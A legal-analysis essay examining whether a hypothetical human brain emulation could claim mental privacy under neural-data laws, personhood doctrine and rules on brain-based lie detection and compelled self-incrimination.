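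The lawyer could conclude that the Recommendation protects mental states rather than tissue. If a record of sweating deserves protection because it may reveal anxiety, a log of Ana's whole mind deserves it much more.

In Horiuchi's main example, which supports this argument, an employer receives a score that classes an applicant as emotionally unstable. The score comes either from a headset that records her neural signals or from software that analyzes her writing and old social media posts. The score, its accuracy and the employer's decision are the same in both cases, so the employer could avoid a law that covers only the headset by using the software. Ana's lawyer could add a case in which Ana is the applicant and the score comes from her simulated neurons. If the law should treat scores from neural signals and from writing alike, it is hard to see why it should treat scores from simulated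 neurons differently.

The Recommendation doesn't specify a legal test, but Horiuchi proposes a common one that applies wherever the data come from. The law would apply once technology produced a score, label or other output that somebody treated as evidence about an identifiable person's mind, or earlier if a system was set up to produce such outputs. The test would cover Ana's distress score, assuming she is a person. But it leaves out raw measurements that nobody has given a mental meaning, so it might not cover logs that the company merely stored. UNESCO's wording suits her better here because it includes data that *allow* inferences, even if nobody has drawn them yet.

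The reply is that the lawyer has confused the source of the data with the kind of being the data describe. Every sensor listed in the 2024 draft, from eye-trackers to blood-pressure monitors, measures a living human body. Adding them to the Recommendation meant that governments should protect more kinds of data that reveal people's minds, but not that they should protect more kinds of mind.

The text's stated foundation supports this reply. Paragraph 20 of the 2024 draft bases human rights on the "inherent dignity of every human being". Feinholz lists respect for human rights and dignity first among the later draft's seven values. The foreword to *Ethical Issues of Neurotechnology*, a preparatory report by UNESCO's bioethics committee, also puts human dignity at the centre of the debate.

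The 2024 draft's treatment of animals is even stronger evidence for the reply. Mice have nervous systems, and data about them can reveal fear or pain, so a draft that aimed to protect mental states wherever they occur would have had to include mice. The draft considered animals and left them out, so the ability to reveal a mental state can't have been enough to qualify data for protection.

The reply is right about whose mind the Recommendation protects, but it doesn't bring back the requirement that Ana have a brain. The 2024 draft describes dignity as "the intrinsic and equal worth of each person", and a person's worth presumably doesn't depend on which organ produces her thoughts. If the law accepted Ana as a human person, dignity would be a reason to protect her, and paragraph 17 would cover her logs whether or not simulated neurons form a nervous system. Otherwise, paragraph 17 wouldn't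 cover them, however much they revealed. Ana would therefore have to establish her personhood under the Recommendation, while in Chile and under the US neural-data definitions she would also have to show that her simulated neurons count as a brain or nervous system.

Ana's sister has a simpler claim, because nobody doubts that she is human. Ana remembers her sister's face and tone of voice during their quarrel, and the company might use those memories to work out what her sister was feeling. Under the adopted wording, parts of Ana's log are plausibly sensitive data about her sister.

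### Other international standards

Other international standards are mostly worded in terms of the brain. The first, according to *Cognitive frontiers* (Radu, 2025), was a 2019 recommendation from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Thirty-nine countries have adhered to its nine principles, one of which is to safeguard "personal brain data". The Organization of American States, to which Chile belongs, published a declaration in 2023 that would protect the privacy of neural activity and treat neural data as sensitive. Ana would qualify no more easily under either text than under Chile's constitutional clause.

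The UN Human Rights Council asked its advisory committee in 2022 to study neurotechnology, and the committee reported in 2024 on the technology's effects on human rights. Like UNESCO's work, the study therefore focuses on humans.

The most promising document for Ana comes from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention. Experts prepared a paper on neural data for the committee of its data-protection treaty, Convention 108. According to Horiuchi, the paper discusses a category that would include information about mental states from both neural and non-neural sources. But he cautions that the paper isn't a treaty text, a recommendation from the committee or an authoritative interpretation by the Council of Europe. A court could reasonably give it no more weight than an academic article.

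Radu reports that the Council of Europe and UNESCO's bioethics committee both concluded that existing human rights should be adapted to neurotechnology and no new ones created. Ana would have difficulty showing that those rights belong to her, as she would with the older rights in Chile's constitution.

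## Whether an emulation can be the person the law protects

The US neural-data laws protect only individuals or consumers, so an elephant has no say over who reads a recording of its brainwaves, even though the recording measures a real nervous system. Ana's claim could fail for the same reason. Even if a court accepted that her simulated neurons produce neural data, it would still have to decide whether she is an individual or consumer whose permission the company needs.

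### Why there has to be a right-holder

Lawyers call a human being a natural person, as distinct from a legal person such as a company or a city. "Individual" in a statute usually means a natural person. State privacy laws define a consumer as an individual who lives in the state, and most exclude people acting as employees or in business. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the "data subject", the identifiable natural person whom the data are about. So if an emulation isn't a natural person, it can't be a consumer or a data subject.

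Without that status, her refusal to let the company read her would have almost no legal effect. She couldn't complain to a regulator or sue. Suing requires standing, which in US courts usually means showing that the defendant injured one of your own legally protected interests. Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that only a person can have standing under current US rules.

Outsiders can't easily sue on Ana's behalf. *PETA's Monkey Speech Claim Fails*, a blog post by the law firm Duane Morris, describes a 2026 case in which the animal-rights group PETA demanded access to laboratory macaques, claiming a First Amendment right to listen to them. The court held that PETA had no standing. Similar reasoning could stop a charity from suing to keep Ana private. It could also stop a charity from suing to have her inspected, since PETA wanted to observe the animals.

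Ana might still be the same legal person as her original, or she might acquire a legal status of her own. If neither happens, the law could impose duties on the company about how it treats her without making her a legal person.

### Is she still the same woman?

Ana, an emulation, remembers signing the consent to the scan and would probably tell a court that she is the woman who signed it. If the court agreed, she would already be a natural person and would need no new law. Whether that consent still binds her is a separate question.

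But the woman who signed is dead by any ordinary medical test, since technicians cut up her brain. Death ends a person's legal existence and her property passes to her heirs, so her sister might have inherited the house before Ana first ran. A court that declared Ana to be the same person would have to take the house back or explain why she no longer owned it. Ana's memories wouldn't help her case much, because the law generally identifies people by their bodies. A man with total amnesia still owns his car and owes his debts, and he wouldn't acquire someone else's property or debts by waking up with their memories.

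A legislature could avoid the problem by making Ana her original's successor, so that the original's privacy rights pass to her. When two companies merge, the survivor takes over the other's contracts and debts, and no judge has to decide whether they are the same company. But a public register shows which company survived, while Ana's host could start a second Ana from its logs, and both would have an equally good claim to be the successor.

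It makes more sense to give each Ana her own right to mental privacy from the moment they diverge than to recognise only the first emulation to run, or one that the original had named in her will. Recognising only one would leave the other Ana unprotected, though she would have just as much to hide. The law can protect both because two people can each have mental privacy, unlike sole ownership of a house.

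Consent is harder to settle for their older memories, which they share. If one Ana lets the company decode her childhood memories, it has decoded the other's too, much as a woman who publishes her genome reveals her identical twin's. Requiring every copy's consent would protect them all, but it would also let one copy block a treatment that another needed.

A paused Ana and a backup of Ana are the same kind of file, though lawmakers would presumably want to treat the first as a sleeping person and the second as a record. They could count a file as a record if another emulation has carried on from the stored state. But the company could then turn a sleeping person into a record just by starting a copy of her.

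The GDPR's preamble excludes the data of deceased persons and lets member countries make their own rules about them. Ana's logs might go unprotected whether they count as data about her original, who is dead, or about Ana herself, whom the law may not recognise. Denmark protects the data of the dead for ten years, which might cover the scan and much of what Ana remembers, but that protection could expire while she was still running. Information in the logs about her living sister would remain protected throughout.

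Ana may well be right that she is the same woman. But arguing this in court would also raise questions about her house, her heirs and all her possible copies, when she only wants to stop the company from reading her. Teo could hardly make the argument, because his original lived only a few days and left him almost nothing to remember.

### A status of her own

No court or legislature seems to have made an AI a legal person. Liebman mentions one apparent exception, Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but the government never released documents to confirm it. Legal theory is less of an obstacle than practice. On what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a person is whatever the law gives rights or duties. The philosopher Richard Tur described personhood as an "empty slot", and on this view a legislature could make Ana a legal person.

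The legal scholar Visa Kurki thinks it is too simple to define a legal person as a holder of rights. If rights protect people's choices, infants have none, yet the law treats them as persons. Animals have some rights under cruelty laws if rights protect interests, but courts say that they aren't persons. Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of "incidents", none of which is necessary or sufficient. Active incidents include making contracts and being liable for harm, while passive ones include owning property, having standing and not being property.

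Kurki's theory suits Ana because she doesn't need to vote or marry to protect her logs. She needs the power to refuse, a claim against unwanted reading and a way to enforce that claim. But a court could also give her the liabilities in the bundle without these protections. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" who could commit mail theft, though the law still treated her as property. Ana could similarly be liable for breaking her contract with a company that still owned her.

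The company can reasonably claim the servers and the copyright in the simulation software. Neither claim has to cover Ana, just as a pacemaker's manufacturer can own the code that keeps a patient alive without owning the patient. A statute could therefore exclude an emulation's state from the host's property and leave the host's other property rights unchanged. But Ana couldn't run without the software, so the company might use its copyright to stop her from moving to another host. The statute would also have to give her a licence to use the software there.

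Ana might not own the copyright in her own writing either. A US appeals court held in 2025 that an AI can't be the author of a work under the Copyright Act. If a court classed her as an AI, the company might be able to publish a letter she wrote to her sister without infringing copyright.

**Corporations** show that a legal person doesn't need a body or a brain, but not that Ana could have mental privacy, because a corporation has no thoughts to protect and holds its rights largely for the benefit of the people behind it. Corporate status might not even help her. If Vermont registered Ana as a company, she could own property and sue, but she still wouldn't be a consumer. It would be more practical for her sister to set up a company that contracts with the host on terms that forbid decoding. That company could sue if the host broke the terms, but whoever controlled it could also waive them.

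Claims that animals are legal persons have mostly failed in US courts. In 2022, New York's highest court voted five to two to reject a claim that the Bronx Zoo was unlawfully confining Happy, an elephant. Her lawyers had sought habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging detention, and the majority held that it protects human liberty. One of the dissenters pointed out that courts had used the same procedure to free enslaved people when the law still treated them as property. The ruling shows that being intelligent and able to suffer isn't enough to qualify for habeas corpus in New York. It doesn't settle Ana's case, because she could argue that she is human, as she could under UNESCO's "humans only" clause.

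In 2014, another New York court rejected a chimpanzee's claim on the ground that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Ana can keep a promise and pay a fine, so that objection wouldn't apply to her. It is a bad objection anyway because, as critics of the decision have noted, infants can't bear duties either.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court has gone much further. Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived in a librarian's home for 18 years when the authorities seized her and moved her to a zoo, where she soon died. In 2022 the court held that wild animals can have rights under the constitution's provisions on nature. It found that the librarian had violated Estrellita's rights by keeping her, and that the authorities had violated them by moving her without considering her particular needs. The second finding is the useful one for Ana, because it applied an animal's rights against officials who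 were supposed to be protecting it. But it depends on the rights of nature, and an emulation on a company's servers would be very hard to count as part of nature.

A guardian exercises rights that someone else already has. An infant can't hire a lawyer, for example, so a guardian sues for her. A court would therefore have to regard Ana as someone with rights before appointing a guardian for her. The guardian could then act for her when she was too distressed to act for herself.

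Of these comparisons, corporations are the best model for creating the legal status, and infants for deciding what it should contain. A statute would be safer than a court ruling because it could address copies and the host's software together.

### Laws against AI personhood

By contrast, legislatures in at least nine US states have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). None of the laws and bills the article surveys distinguishes current AI from later systems, and none is set to expire unless renewed.

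Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), bars personhood for "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but defines none of these terms. Liebman's account of how it passed gives reason to be careful about reading such laws literally. The first version said only "animals" and made no exception for corporations. Its sponsor soon introduced another that added "nonhuman", apparently because she had realized that "animals" includes humans, and that also protected corporations.

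Utah followed in 2024 with a list of eleven kinds of thing that no "governmental entity" may recognise as a legal person. The text in the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) includes artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, again without defining either. Whether it covers Ana depends on three items:

- **"Artificial intelligence".** Engineers made Ana, and she is intelligent, so the words can cover her. But people normally use the term for systems that somebody programmed or trained, while Ana's intelligence comes from a particular woman's brain. The distinction isn't new to legal writing. Muzyka (2014), in *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, already named the two separately.
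- **"An inanimate object".** The server is one. Ana would reply that she is a process running on it, and that anything with thoughts and moods is hardly inanimate.
- **"Any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being".** Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and a court would probably say that software has no species. That also gets Ana out of this item, because taxonomic domains classify living organisms.

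So if Ana falls outside the first two items, Utah's statute doesn't require her to be human. But its sponsor said the bill identifies personhood with being a human being "and that's it", so I would not expect a Utah judge to accept this reading.

 The ban binds judges more firmly than legislators in any case, because a later legislature can amend or repeal an ordinary statute.

No court has yet decided whether the ban is valid. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had represented Happy, sued in January 2025, arguing that legislators were taking over the courts' job. State of Utah (2025) replied that the challengers lacked standing, and a trial judge dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the statute was constitutional.

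North Dakota doesn't really belong on lists of these laws, though it often appears on them, including The Regulatory Review's. Liebman explains that its legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person".

Tennessee's law is the hardest for Ana to overcome. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the original bill defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. In April 2026 the Senate replaced this with a rule that "person", as used in the state's code, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine". FastDemocracy records that the bill became law the same month. Ana could argue that she is neither the software nor the hardware but the person they produce, just as a woman isn't her neurons. A court would probably reject this as too clever. One of the sponsors,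 Senator Mark Pody, wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life", according to Michele Reneau's campaign, and Ana's servers are plainly man-made. Still, the law only defines "person" for Tennessee's statutes, and it can't override any rights Ana might have under the federal constitution.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the sponsor hoped to bring back some of his ideas, which suggests the bill had failed.

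The Regulatory Review proposes that such laws either expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or be reviewed after a major scientific assessment of AI's cognitive states. Expiry would serve Ana better, because a human emulation could arrive without anyone learning anything new about AI, and the review might then never happen.

### Duties without a person

The company could owe duties regarding Ana even if she had no rights. Idaho denies animals personhood but still punishes cruelty to them. US states began passing anti-cruelty laws in 1821, at first often to protect public morals and owners' property, though many now protect animals for their own sake. Utah's pet trust law goes a little further. The Nonhuman Rights Project points out that it treats pets like legal persons for one limited purpose, to ensure that money left for their care is spent on it. Under a similar law for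 emulations, Ana's original could have left money for her hosting and appointed a trustee to refuse unnecessary logging.

But cruelty law is a poor model for mental privacy. An inspector who suspects that a farmer is starving his cows can examine them without their consent. A law that protected Ana in the same way would give the welfare agency a reason to read her mind and give her no way to refuse.

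Medical confidentiality is a better model. US health-privacy rules protect a patient's records for 50 years after her death, so the people who hold them still have duties when she can no longer complain. A legislature could likewise forbid hosts to decode an emulation's thoughts, whether or not it regarded her as a person. But someone else would have the power to make exceptions, as the administrator of a dead patient's estate usually does for her records. Ana's sister might therefore be able to authorise a reading that Ana opposed, perhaps to find out what Ana thought about their quarrel.

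Some of the pending bills could close off this option too. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and deny them personhood. If "AI system" included Ana, the welfare agency would have no legal basis for treating her distress as real, but the company could keep reading her logs for its own purposes.

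## Brain-based lie detection and compelled reading of a mind

If a court accepted Ana as a person, it would next have to decide when the authorities may read her mind. No court has ruled on reading an emulation, but several have had to decide whether lie detectors work and whether the authorities may use one on somebody who refuses. A host with Ana's complete state would have a far better instrument than any lie detector, so an objection based on the machine's unreliability may not protect her.

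### Lying and recognising

Researchers have tried to detect both lying and recognition from brain activity. A deception test looks for a difference between a person's brain activity when she lies and when she tells the truth. A concealed information test looks for signs that she recognises something only a person involved in a crime would know, whether or not she is lying.

Many deception studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to which parts of the brain are working harder. Lying presumably takes extra effort because the liar has to hold back the truth. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, most studies found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex when people deceived or concealed something. But the group results varied, and even similar experiments did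 not fully replicate one another's results.

The psychologist David Lykken introduced the concealed information test. *Belief or disbelief in feedback influences the detection efficiency of the feedback* gives the example of a suspect who sees the word "knife" among "gun", "brick", "ice pick" and "rope". If the crime involved a knife, a guilty person should react differently to that word, while an innocent person should react to all five in much the same way. By luck alone, an innocent person would react most strongly to the right item about one time in five. The chance of doing so on six separate questions is

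$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{15{,}625}$$

This calculation assumes that she knows none of the answers and that no item stands out to her for some other reason.

The brain-based version usually measures the P300, an electrical wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after someone notices something significant or surprising. In Brain Fingerprinting, a commercial technique developed by Lawrence Farwell, the examiner mixes details of the crime with irrelevant items and with "targets" that the person definitely knows. *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting* describes how software then resamples the recordings 1,000 times to test whether her response to the crime details is more like her response to the targets or to the irrelevant items. The software reports that she has the information only if the probability is at least 90 percent, and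 it can also return "indeterminate".

Neither test reads a memory. A strong P300 to the knife shows that the knife means something to her, but not what it means.

### Beating the test

In *Lying in the Scanner* (2011), Giorgio Ganis and colleagues showed volunteers in an fMRI scanner dates that included their own birthday, which they had to pretend not to recognise. The researchers detected the concealment with 100 percent accuracy. They then taught the volunteers to make an imperceptible finger or toe movement whenever certain irrelevant dates appeared. This gave those dates a meaning too, and accuracy fell to 33 percent.

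Later work has made some tests harder to beat. In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) told participants during the test how well they were hiding what they knew. Mental countermeasures made the P300 to the hidden item less useful, but the P300 to the feedback still separated people well (0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In *Countering Countermeasures*, Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) flashed the items so quickly that people had little chance to identify which ones to counter. But *Subtle Gaze and Pupil Dynamics*, from March 2026, still reports that existing tests vary in how well they resist countermeasures and are often limited by their equipment.

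Practice at lying may also help people evade detection. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions Discriminates Infrequent but not Frequent Liars* describes a study that measured blood oxygen by shining light through the skulls of 32 young adults. The researchers could pick out only the people who seldom lied. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* raises a related concern that well-rehearsed stories may take almost no effort to tell. Belief in the detector matters too. *Deception research today* describes an fMRI experiment in which lies and truths produced larger differences in the brain when participants thought a lie detector was switched on.

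### A defendant who wanted a scan

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive treatment than his doctors had given. He offered an fMRI test as proof that he had acted in good faith. Stranch (2012), writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, called the admissibility of such a test a new question for any court in the country.

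Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold the test, scanned Semrau twice in December 2009. Semrau followed instructions on the scanner's display to lie or tell the truth about the billing, and these questions were mixed with neutral ones such as "Is today Tuesday?" The first scan, about the billing codes, classified him as "not deceptive". The second, about charges for a different procedure, classified him as deceptive. Laken blamed fatigue and scanned him again on the second topic in January, and Semrau passed.

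Laken reported laboratory accuracy of 86 to 97 percent, though one of his later studies, which used a mock act of sabotage, found only 71 percent. *More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a forensic-science law blog, welcomes the court's recognition that describing a test's errors requires two numbers: how often it misses liars and how often it labels honest people as liars. Laken's test did very badly on the second measure in one 2009 study, correctly identifying honest people only 6 percent of the time.

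In his report on Semrau, Laken took this to mean that a "deceptive" result in someone who claims to be truthful is right only 6 percent of the time. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified at the hearing, said that the conclusion didn't follow. If a test flagged all of 100 liars and 94 of 100 honest people, 100 of the 194 people flagged would be liars, so a "deceptive" result would be right about 52 percent of the time.

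The trial court excluded the evidence, and the appeals court agreed. Laken had studied people aged 18 to 50 who told small lies about mock crimes, while Semrau was 63 and faced prison over events several years earlier. No one could check the result, since only Semrau knew what he had intended. Laken also conceded that the scans measured truthfulness across all the answers together, so Semrau could have lied about some of them. The prosecution hadn't known about the test, so Semrau could have kept quiet about a failure.

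Stranch was particularly troubled by the third scan, because the same excuse could justify retesting anyone until he passed. If a liar had a one-in-five chance of passing each scan, he would have nearly an even chance of passing at least one of three. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision right, at least given what people then knew about the technology. That qualification matters for Ana because the decision rests almost entirely on the quality of the evidence. Semrau had volunteered, so the court had no reason to decide whether the authorities could have scanned him by force.

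### Suspects who refused

Indian police used brain tests quite freely, and in June 2008 a court in Pune convicted a student, Aditi Sharma, of poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic. She had agreed to a test in which she sat silently with electrodes on her head while an examiner read out statements such as "I bought arsenic". The software was supposed to distinguish things she had done from things she had only heard about. Independent researchers hadn't validated that claim, but the judge relied on the result. A higher court later released her on bail while she appealed.

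Two years later, in May 2010, India's Supreme Court decided *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka*, a group of appeals about people whom investigators wanted to test without their consent. Chief Justice Balakrishnan's judgment covered P300 tests, polygraphs and narcoanalysis, which is questioning under a drug that lowers inhibitions. The court held that nobody may be forced to undergo any of them, in a criminal investigation or otherwise.

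India's constitution forbids compelling an accused person "to be a witness against himself", but a 1961 judgment had let the police take fingerprints and handwriting samples because these don't convey what a person knows. The government reasonably argued that someone wearing electrodes doesn't tell the police anything either. Balakrishnan answered that the examiner still gets knowledge from the person's mind that the police couldn't otherwise have had. The lack of a voluntary statement hardly helps the government, since the test conveys what the person knows whether or not they want it to.

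He also distinguished the privacy of the body from the privacy of mental processes. The law already let the police take blood by force, but he refused to extend that power to what a person knows. He added that even the best lawyer can't help a client who can't control her answers and may not learn for months what she revealed.

Much of the judgment criticises the tests' reliability. An innocent person might recognise the murder weapon, for example, from having seen the crime or followed the news. But Balakrishnan also wrote that the right against self-incrimination protects both the reliability of statements and the choice to make them, so a court that wanted to read Ana would be only half right to say that *Selvi* was about unreliable tests. The judgment also strictly limits voluntary tests. A person must agree to them before a magistrate, with a lawyer, and even then the results aren't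 evidence. The prosecution may only use what the police go on to find with the help of those results.

India's Supreme Court confirmed the *Selvi* rules in June 2025. A woman had disappeared, and her family suspected her husband. While considering his request for bail, the High Court in Patna accepted a police officer's proposal to give narcoanalysis to all the accused. Pachauri (2025), in *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in India*, regards the High Court's order as defying settled law. Karol (2025), in *Amlesh Kumar v. The State of Bihar*, set the order aside and added that an accused person has no absolute right to a test even if he asks for one, because a court must first examine whether his consent is free and the safeguards are adequate. The case concerned a drug rather than electrodes, but Karol repeated the rules for all three techniques.

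### Search and silence in US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A scan that revealed what someone knew would almost certainly count as a search, so the police would normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. In Ana's case they would probably take the warrant to the company, or try to do without one. US courts have often held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to apply this rule to a phone company's records of a customer's movements, partly because they revealed so much about his life. A log of Ana's mind reveals far more, and she has even less choice about handing it over, since she can't exist without producing it.

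A warrant resolves only the objection about search. The Fifth Amendment separately bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, and the Supreme Court set limits on that privilege in *Schmerber v. California* (1966). Police had a doctor take blood from an injured driver against his will, and tests showed that he was drunk. The court held that the privilege covers testimony and other communication but not physical evidence, so the prosecution could use the blood. Balakrishnan notes that Justice Brennan saw how lie detectors would strain this distinction. A lie detector measures the body, yet Brennan thought that forcing someone to take such a test would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". Lie detection wasn't at issue in the case, so his remark isn't binding.

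*Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990) shows how fine the distinction between physical and testimonial evidence can be. The police asked a drunk driver for the date of his sixth birthday, and he couldn't work it out. The Supreme Court treated his slurred speech as physical evidence but his failure to give the date as testimonial, because the prosecution wanted the jury to infer something from the content of his answer.

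Nita Farahany, a US legal scholar, argues in *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012) that neuroscience makes the distinction between physical and testimonial evidence unworkable. She proposes four kinds of evidence instead. The examples from Ana's case are additions to Farahany's scheme.

| Kind of evidence | From a person with a biological brain | From Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Her fingerprints or blood type | A pattern in her state that shows which copy she is |
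| Automatic | Her racing pulse | Her distress score |
| Memorialized | Her diary, photographs or memories | Her stored memory of the quarrel with her sister |
| Uttered | Her answer to a question, spoken or silent | The reply she thinks but doesn't give |

Farahany's scheme mainly describes where existing doctrine leads. Courts protect compelled utterances but generally not the contents of papers that already exist, because nobody forced the owner to write them. If a memory is like a paper, the police may take it, which is an uncomfortable conclusion. A P300 is hard to classify because it is an automatic response that reveals a memory.

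Whether the right to silence should cover brain readings depends on why people have that right. One traditional reason is that it's cruel to make a guilty person choose between confessing, lying under oath and going to jail for refusing to answer. A brain reading doesn't force that choice, so if that is the reason for the right, the right doesn't apply. Another reason is that the authorities should build their case without using the suspect's mind as a source. If that is the reason, a brain reading is worse than an interrogation, because a suspect can refuse to answer a detective.

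The second reason fits the way people value silence. A right to silence would be odd if it let a suspect refuse to speak but let an examiner take the answer from her head. But this reason needs a limit, because the police have always used evidence of what people think, including diaries and guilty looks. Michael Pardo, a law professor whom Balakrishnan quotes, would count lie-detector results as testimonial because they are evidence of what the suspect knows or believes, though a blush can also be evidence of what she knows or believes.

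Balakrishnan also quotes a narrower proposal by Ronald Allen and M. Kristin Mace, in which the privilege protects the "substantive results of cognition", meaning what someone has worked out or knows, but not simple responses such as fear or hunger. The right to silence would then cover Ana's quarrel but not her distress score. That seems about right for a criminal case, where the prosecution wants facts from her, but it gives her no protection against an agency that only wants to know how she feels.

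The Fifth Amendment wouldn't help her much as a witness, either. If the authorities wanted her memories to prosecute the company for mistreating her, her answers wouldn't incriminate her, and a US court could order her to testify. A duty to answer questions in court is very different from a duty to open one's memory to a search, but that difference doesn't come from the Fifth Amendment. *Selvi* protects her much better, because it forbids forced tests on witnesses and victims too.

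### European human rights law

The European Court of Human Rights draws the line differently. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), it said that the right to silence doesn't extend to material that "has an existence independent of the will of the suspect", such as documents, blood and tissue for DNA tests. A memory arguably qualifies, since nobody can decide not to have it, but the brain wave that reveals it arguably doesn't, because it appears only when an examiner shows the suspect a picture to provoke it.

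In *Coercive Brain-Reading in Criminal Justice* (2022), the Dutch legal scholar Sjors Ligthart examines each right in the European Convention on Human Rights and concludes that the Convention doesn't always forbid forced brain reading. The right to private life has exceptions, so a mild and accurate test for a serious offence might be lawful. Freedom of thought could still rule the test out, but the European Court of Human Rights doesn't seem to have decided whether merely observing a thought interferes with that freedom.

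Saunders is bad for Ana because her log exists on a server before any detective investigates her, and it continues to exist regardless of her will. If that is enough to put the log outside the privilege against self-incrimination, she has less protection than a suspect in a laboratory, from whom the police must first provoke a response.

### What exact recording changes

Several objections about reliability disappear if the authorities can read Ana's state directly. They have no blurred signal to interpret. Nobody has to keep her awake, because a technician could choose a moment when she was rested. A trick like the one Ganis taught his volunteers would appear in the record, if the inspector knew how to look for it.

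Checking the answer becomes easier, but only in part. If Ana lives in a simulated house, the company may have a log of what happened there and could compare her memory with the log. The company could perhaps also see whether she learned about a crime by committing it or by reading the news. It has no such log for anything that happened before the scan, so her memory of what she did as a biological woman is as hard to verify as Semrau's intentions were.

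An accurate reading of a memory can still give a false account of an event, because the memory itself may be wrong. Balakrishnan mentions "memory-hardening", in which people come to believe an inaccurate version of an event, often a traumatic one. If this had happened to Ana, her state would contain the inaccurate version. The decoder may also be wrong. Engineers would have to train it on examples where they already knew what someone was thinking, and these would mostly be ordinary thoughts or lies told on instruction. Laken's evidence was excluded because of the same gap between laboratory and real life.

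An exact record could also make these mistakes harder to spot. Both courts feared that jurors or judges would treat a lie detector as infallible. A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that Ana's record was accurate to the last neuron, and the jury might not realize that the decoder could still misread it.

The objections of principle mostly still apply to Ana, but those based on physical force do not. The Indian court also found that forced testing was cruel, inhuman or degrading, and it stressed that the subject is effectively in custody. Reading Ana's log needs no restraint or electrodes, and she might never notice. But the objection that the authorities are taking away the choice between silence and speech applies more strongly to her than to anyone in these cases, because she has only a legal veto, while a biological suspect can also ruin a brain scan by moving her head.

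### A copy from last month

Suppose Ana's server broke down last month, and she let the welfare agency keep a copy of her state so its technicians could look for damage. Her sister has now discovered that somebody emptied her bank account two months ago. The police suspect Ana, who refuses to answer questions. They want to search the agency's copy for a memory of the theft or, failing that, run the copy and question it.

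The agency holds the copy lawfully, but that doesn't determine what anyone may do with it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest still generally need a warrant to search it. *United States v. Ganias* is closer to Ana's case. Investigators copied an accountant's hard drives under a warrant, kept files outside its scope for about two and a half years, and then got a new warrant to search them for evidence of a different crime. An appeals panel held in 2014 that this violated the Fourth Amendment. The full court later let the conviction stand because the investigators had acted in good faith, without deciding whether they had violated the amendment.

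Courts elsewhere have separated taking, keeping and using in a similar way. Balakrishnan cites an English judgment that did so for fingerprints and DNA samples, and allowed the police to keep those of people who were never convicted. The European Court of Human Rights overturned that result in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), because keeping everyone's samples indefinitely was disproportionate. Balakrishnan saw no constitutional problem with keeping DNA, but he warned that using it for "testimonial purposes" might be open to challenge. That warning supports Ana's case, because she agreed to a search for damage and the police want to use the same file as her testimony.

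The police should at least need a warrant to search an emulation, and it should name the memory they are looking for. They would still have trouble staying within the warrant. Nobody knows how to find one memory in a map of a brain's connections, and a program that could do it might have to decode thousands of others first.

The right to silence is harder to apply. Reading a file doesn't compel Ana to do anything, so existing US and European rules would probably allow it. *Selvi* also has a gap, because Balakrishnan treated thoughts differently from documents partly on the grounds that investigators can't already possess them, and these investigators already have Ana's thoughts on file. Yet if the right to silence protected only against being made to act, an emulation would have no such right, because her host records everything she might have refused to say. A court should therefore treat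 a decoded memory of the theft as Ana's testimony, even though this would go beyond current US, European and Indian law.

The police could try to avoid decoding by using a recognition test. They would run the copy for half a second, show it the page where the thief typed in the password, and look for a sign of recognition. The test works only while the copy is running, so if emulations are conscious, the police would have to wake the person up to carry out the search. That looks much more like questioning a suspect than reading her diary.

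If the police ran the copy for a full interview, its answers would clearly be testimony, and it would need its own lawyer and its own warning. The police might argue that the copy isn't Ana, because the two have been separate for a month. They could then say that the right to silence covers only evidence against oneself, so either one can be made to testify against the other.

The trouble with this argument is that the copy is as guilty or innocent of the theft as Ana is, and if she committed it, the copy remembers it too. Its answers would therefore also incriminate itself. US prosecutors could get around that by granting the copy immunity, which would let them compel it to testify as long as they didn't use its answers, or anything the answers led to, against it. They could then use the answers against Ana. Prosecutors could turn any emulation with a backup into a witness against herself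 this way. To prevent this, courts would have to treat what a copy reveals about the shared past as testimony from both of them, so that prosecutors couldn't use the copy's compelled answers against Ana, even after granting the copy immunity.

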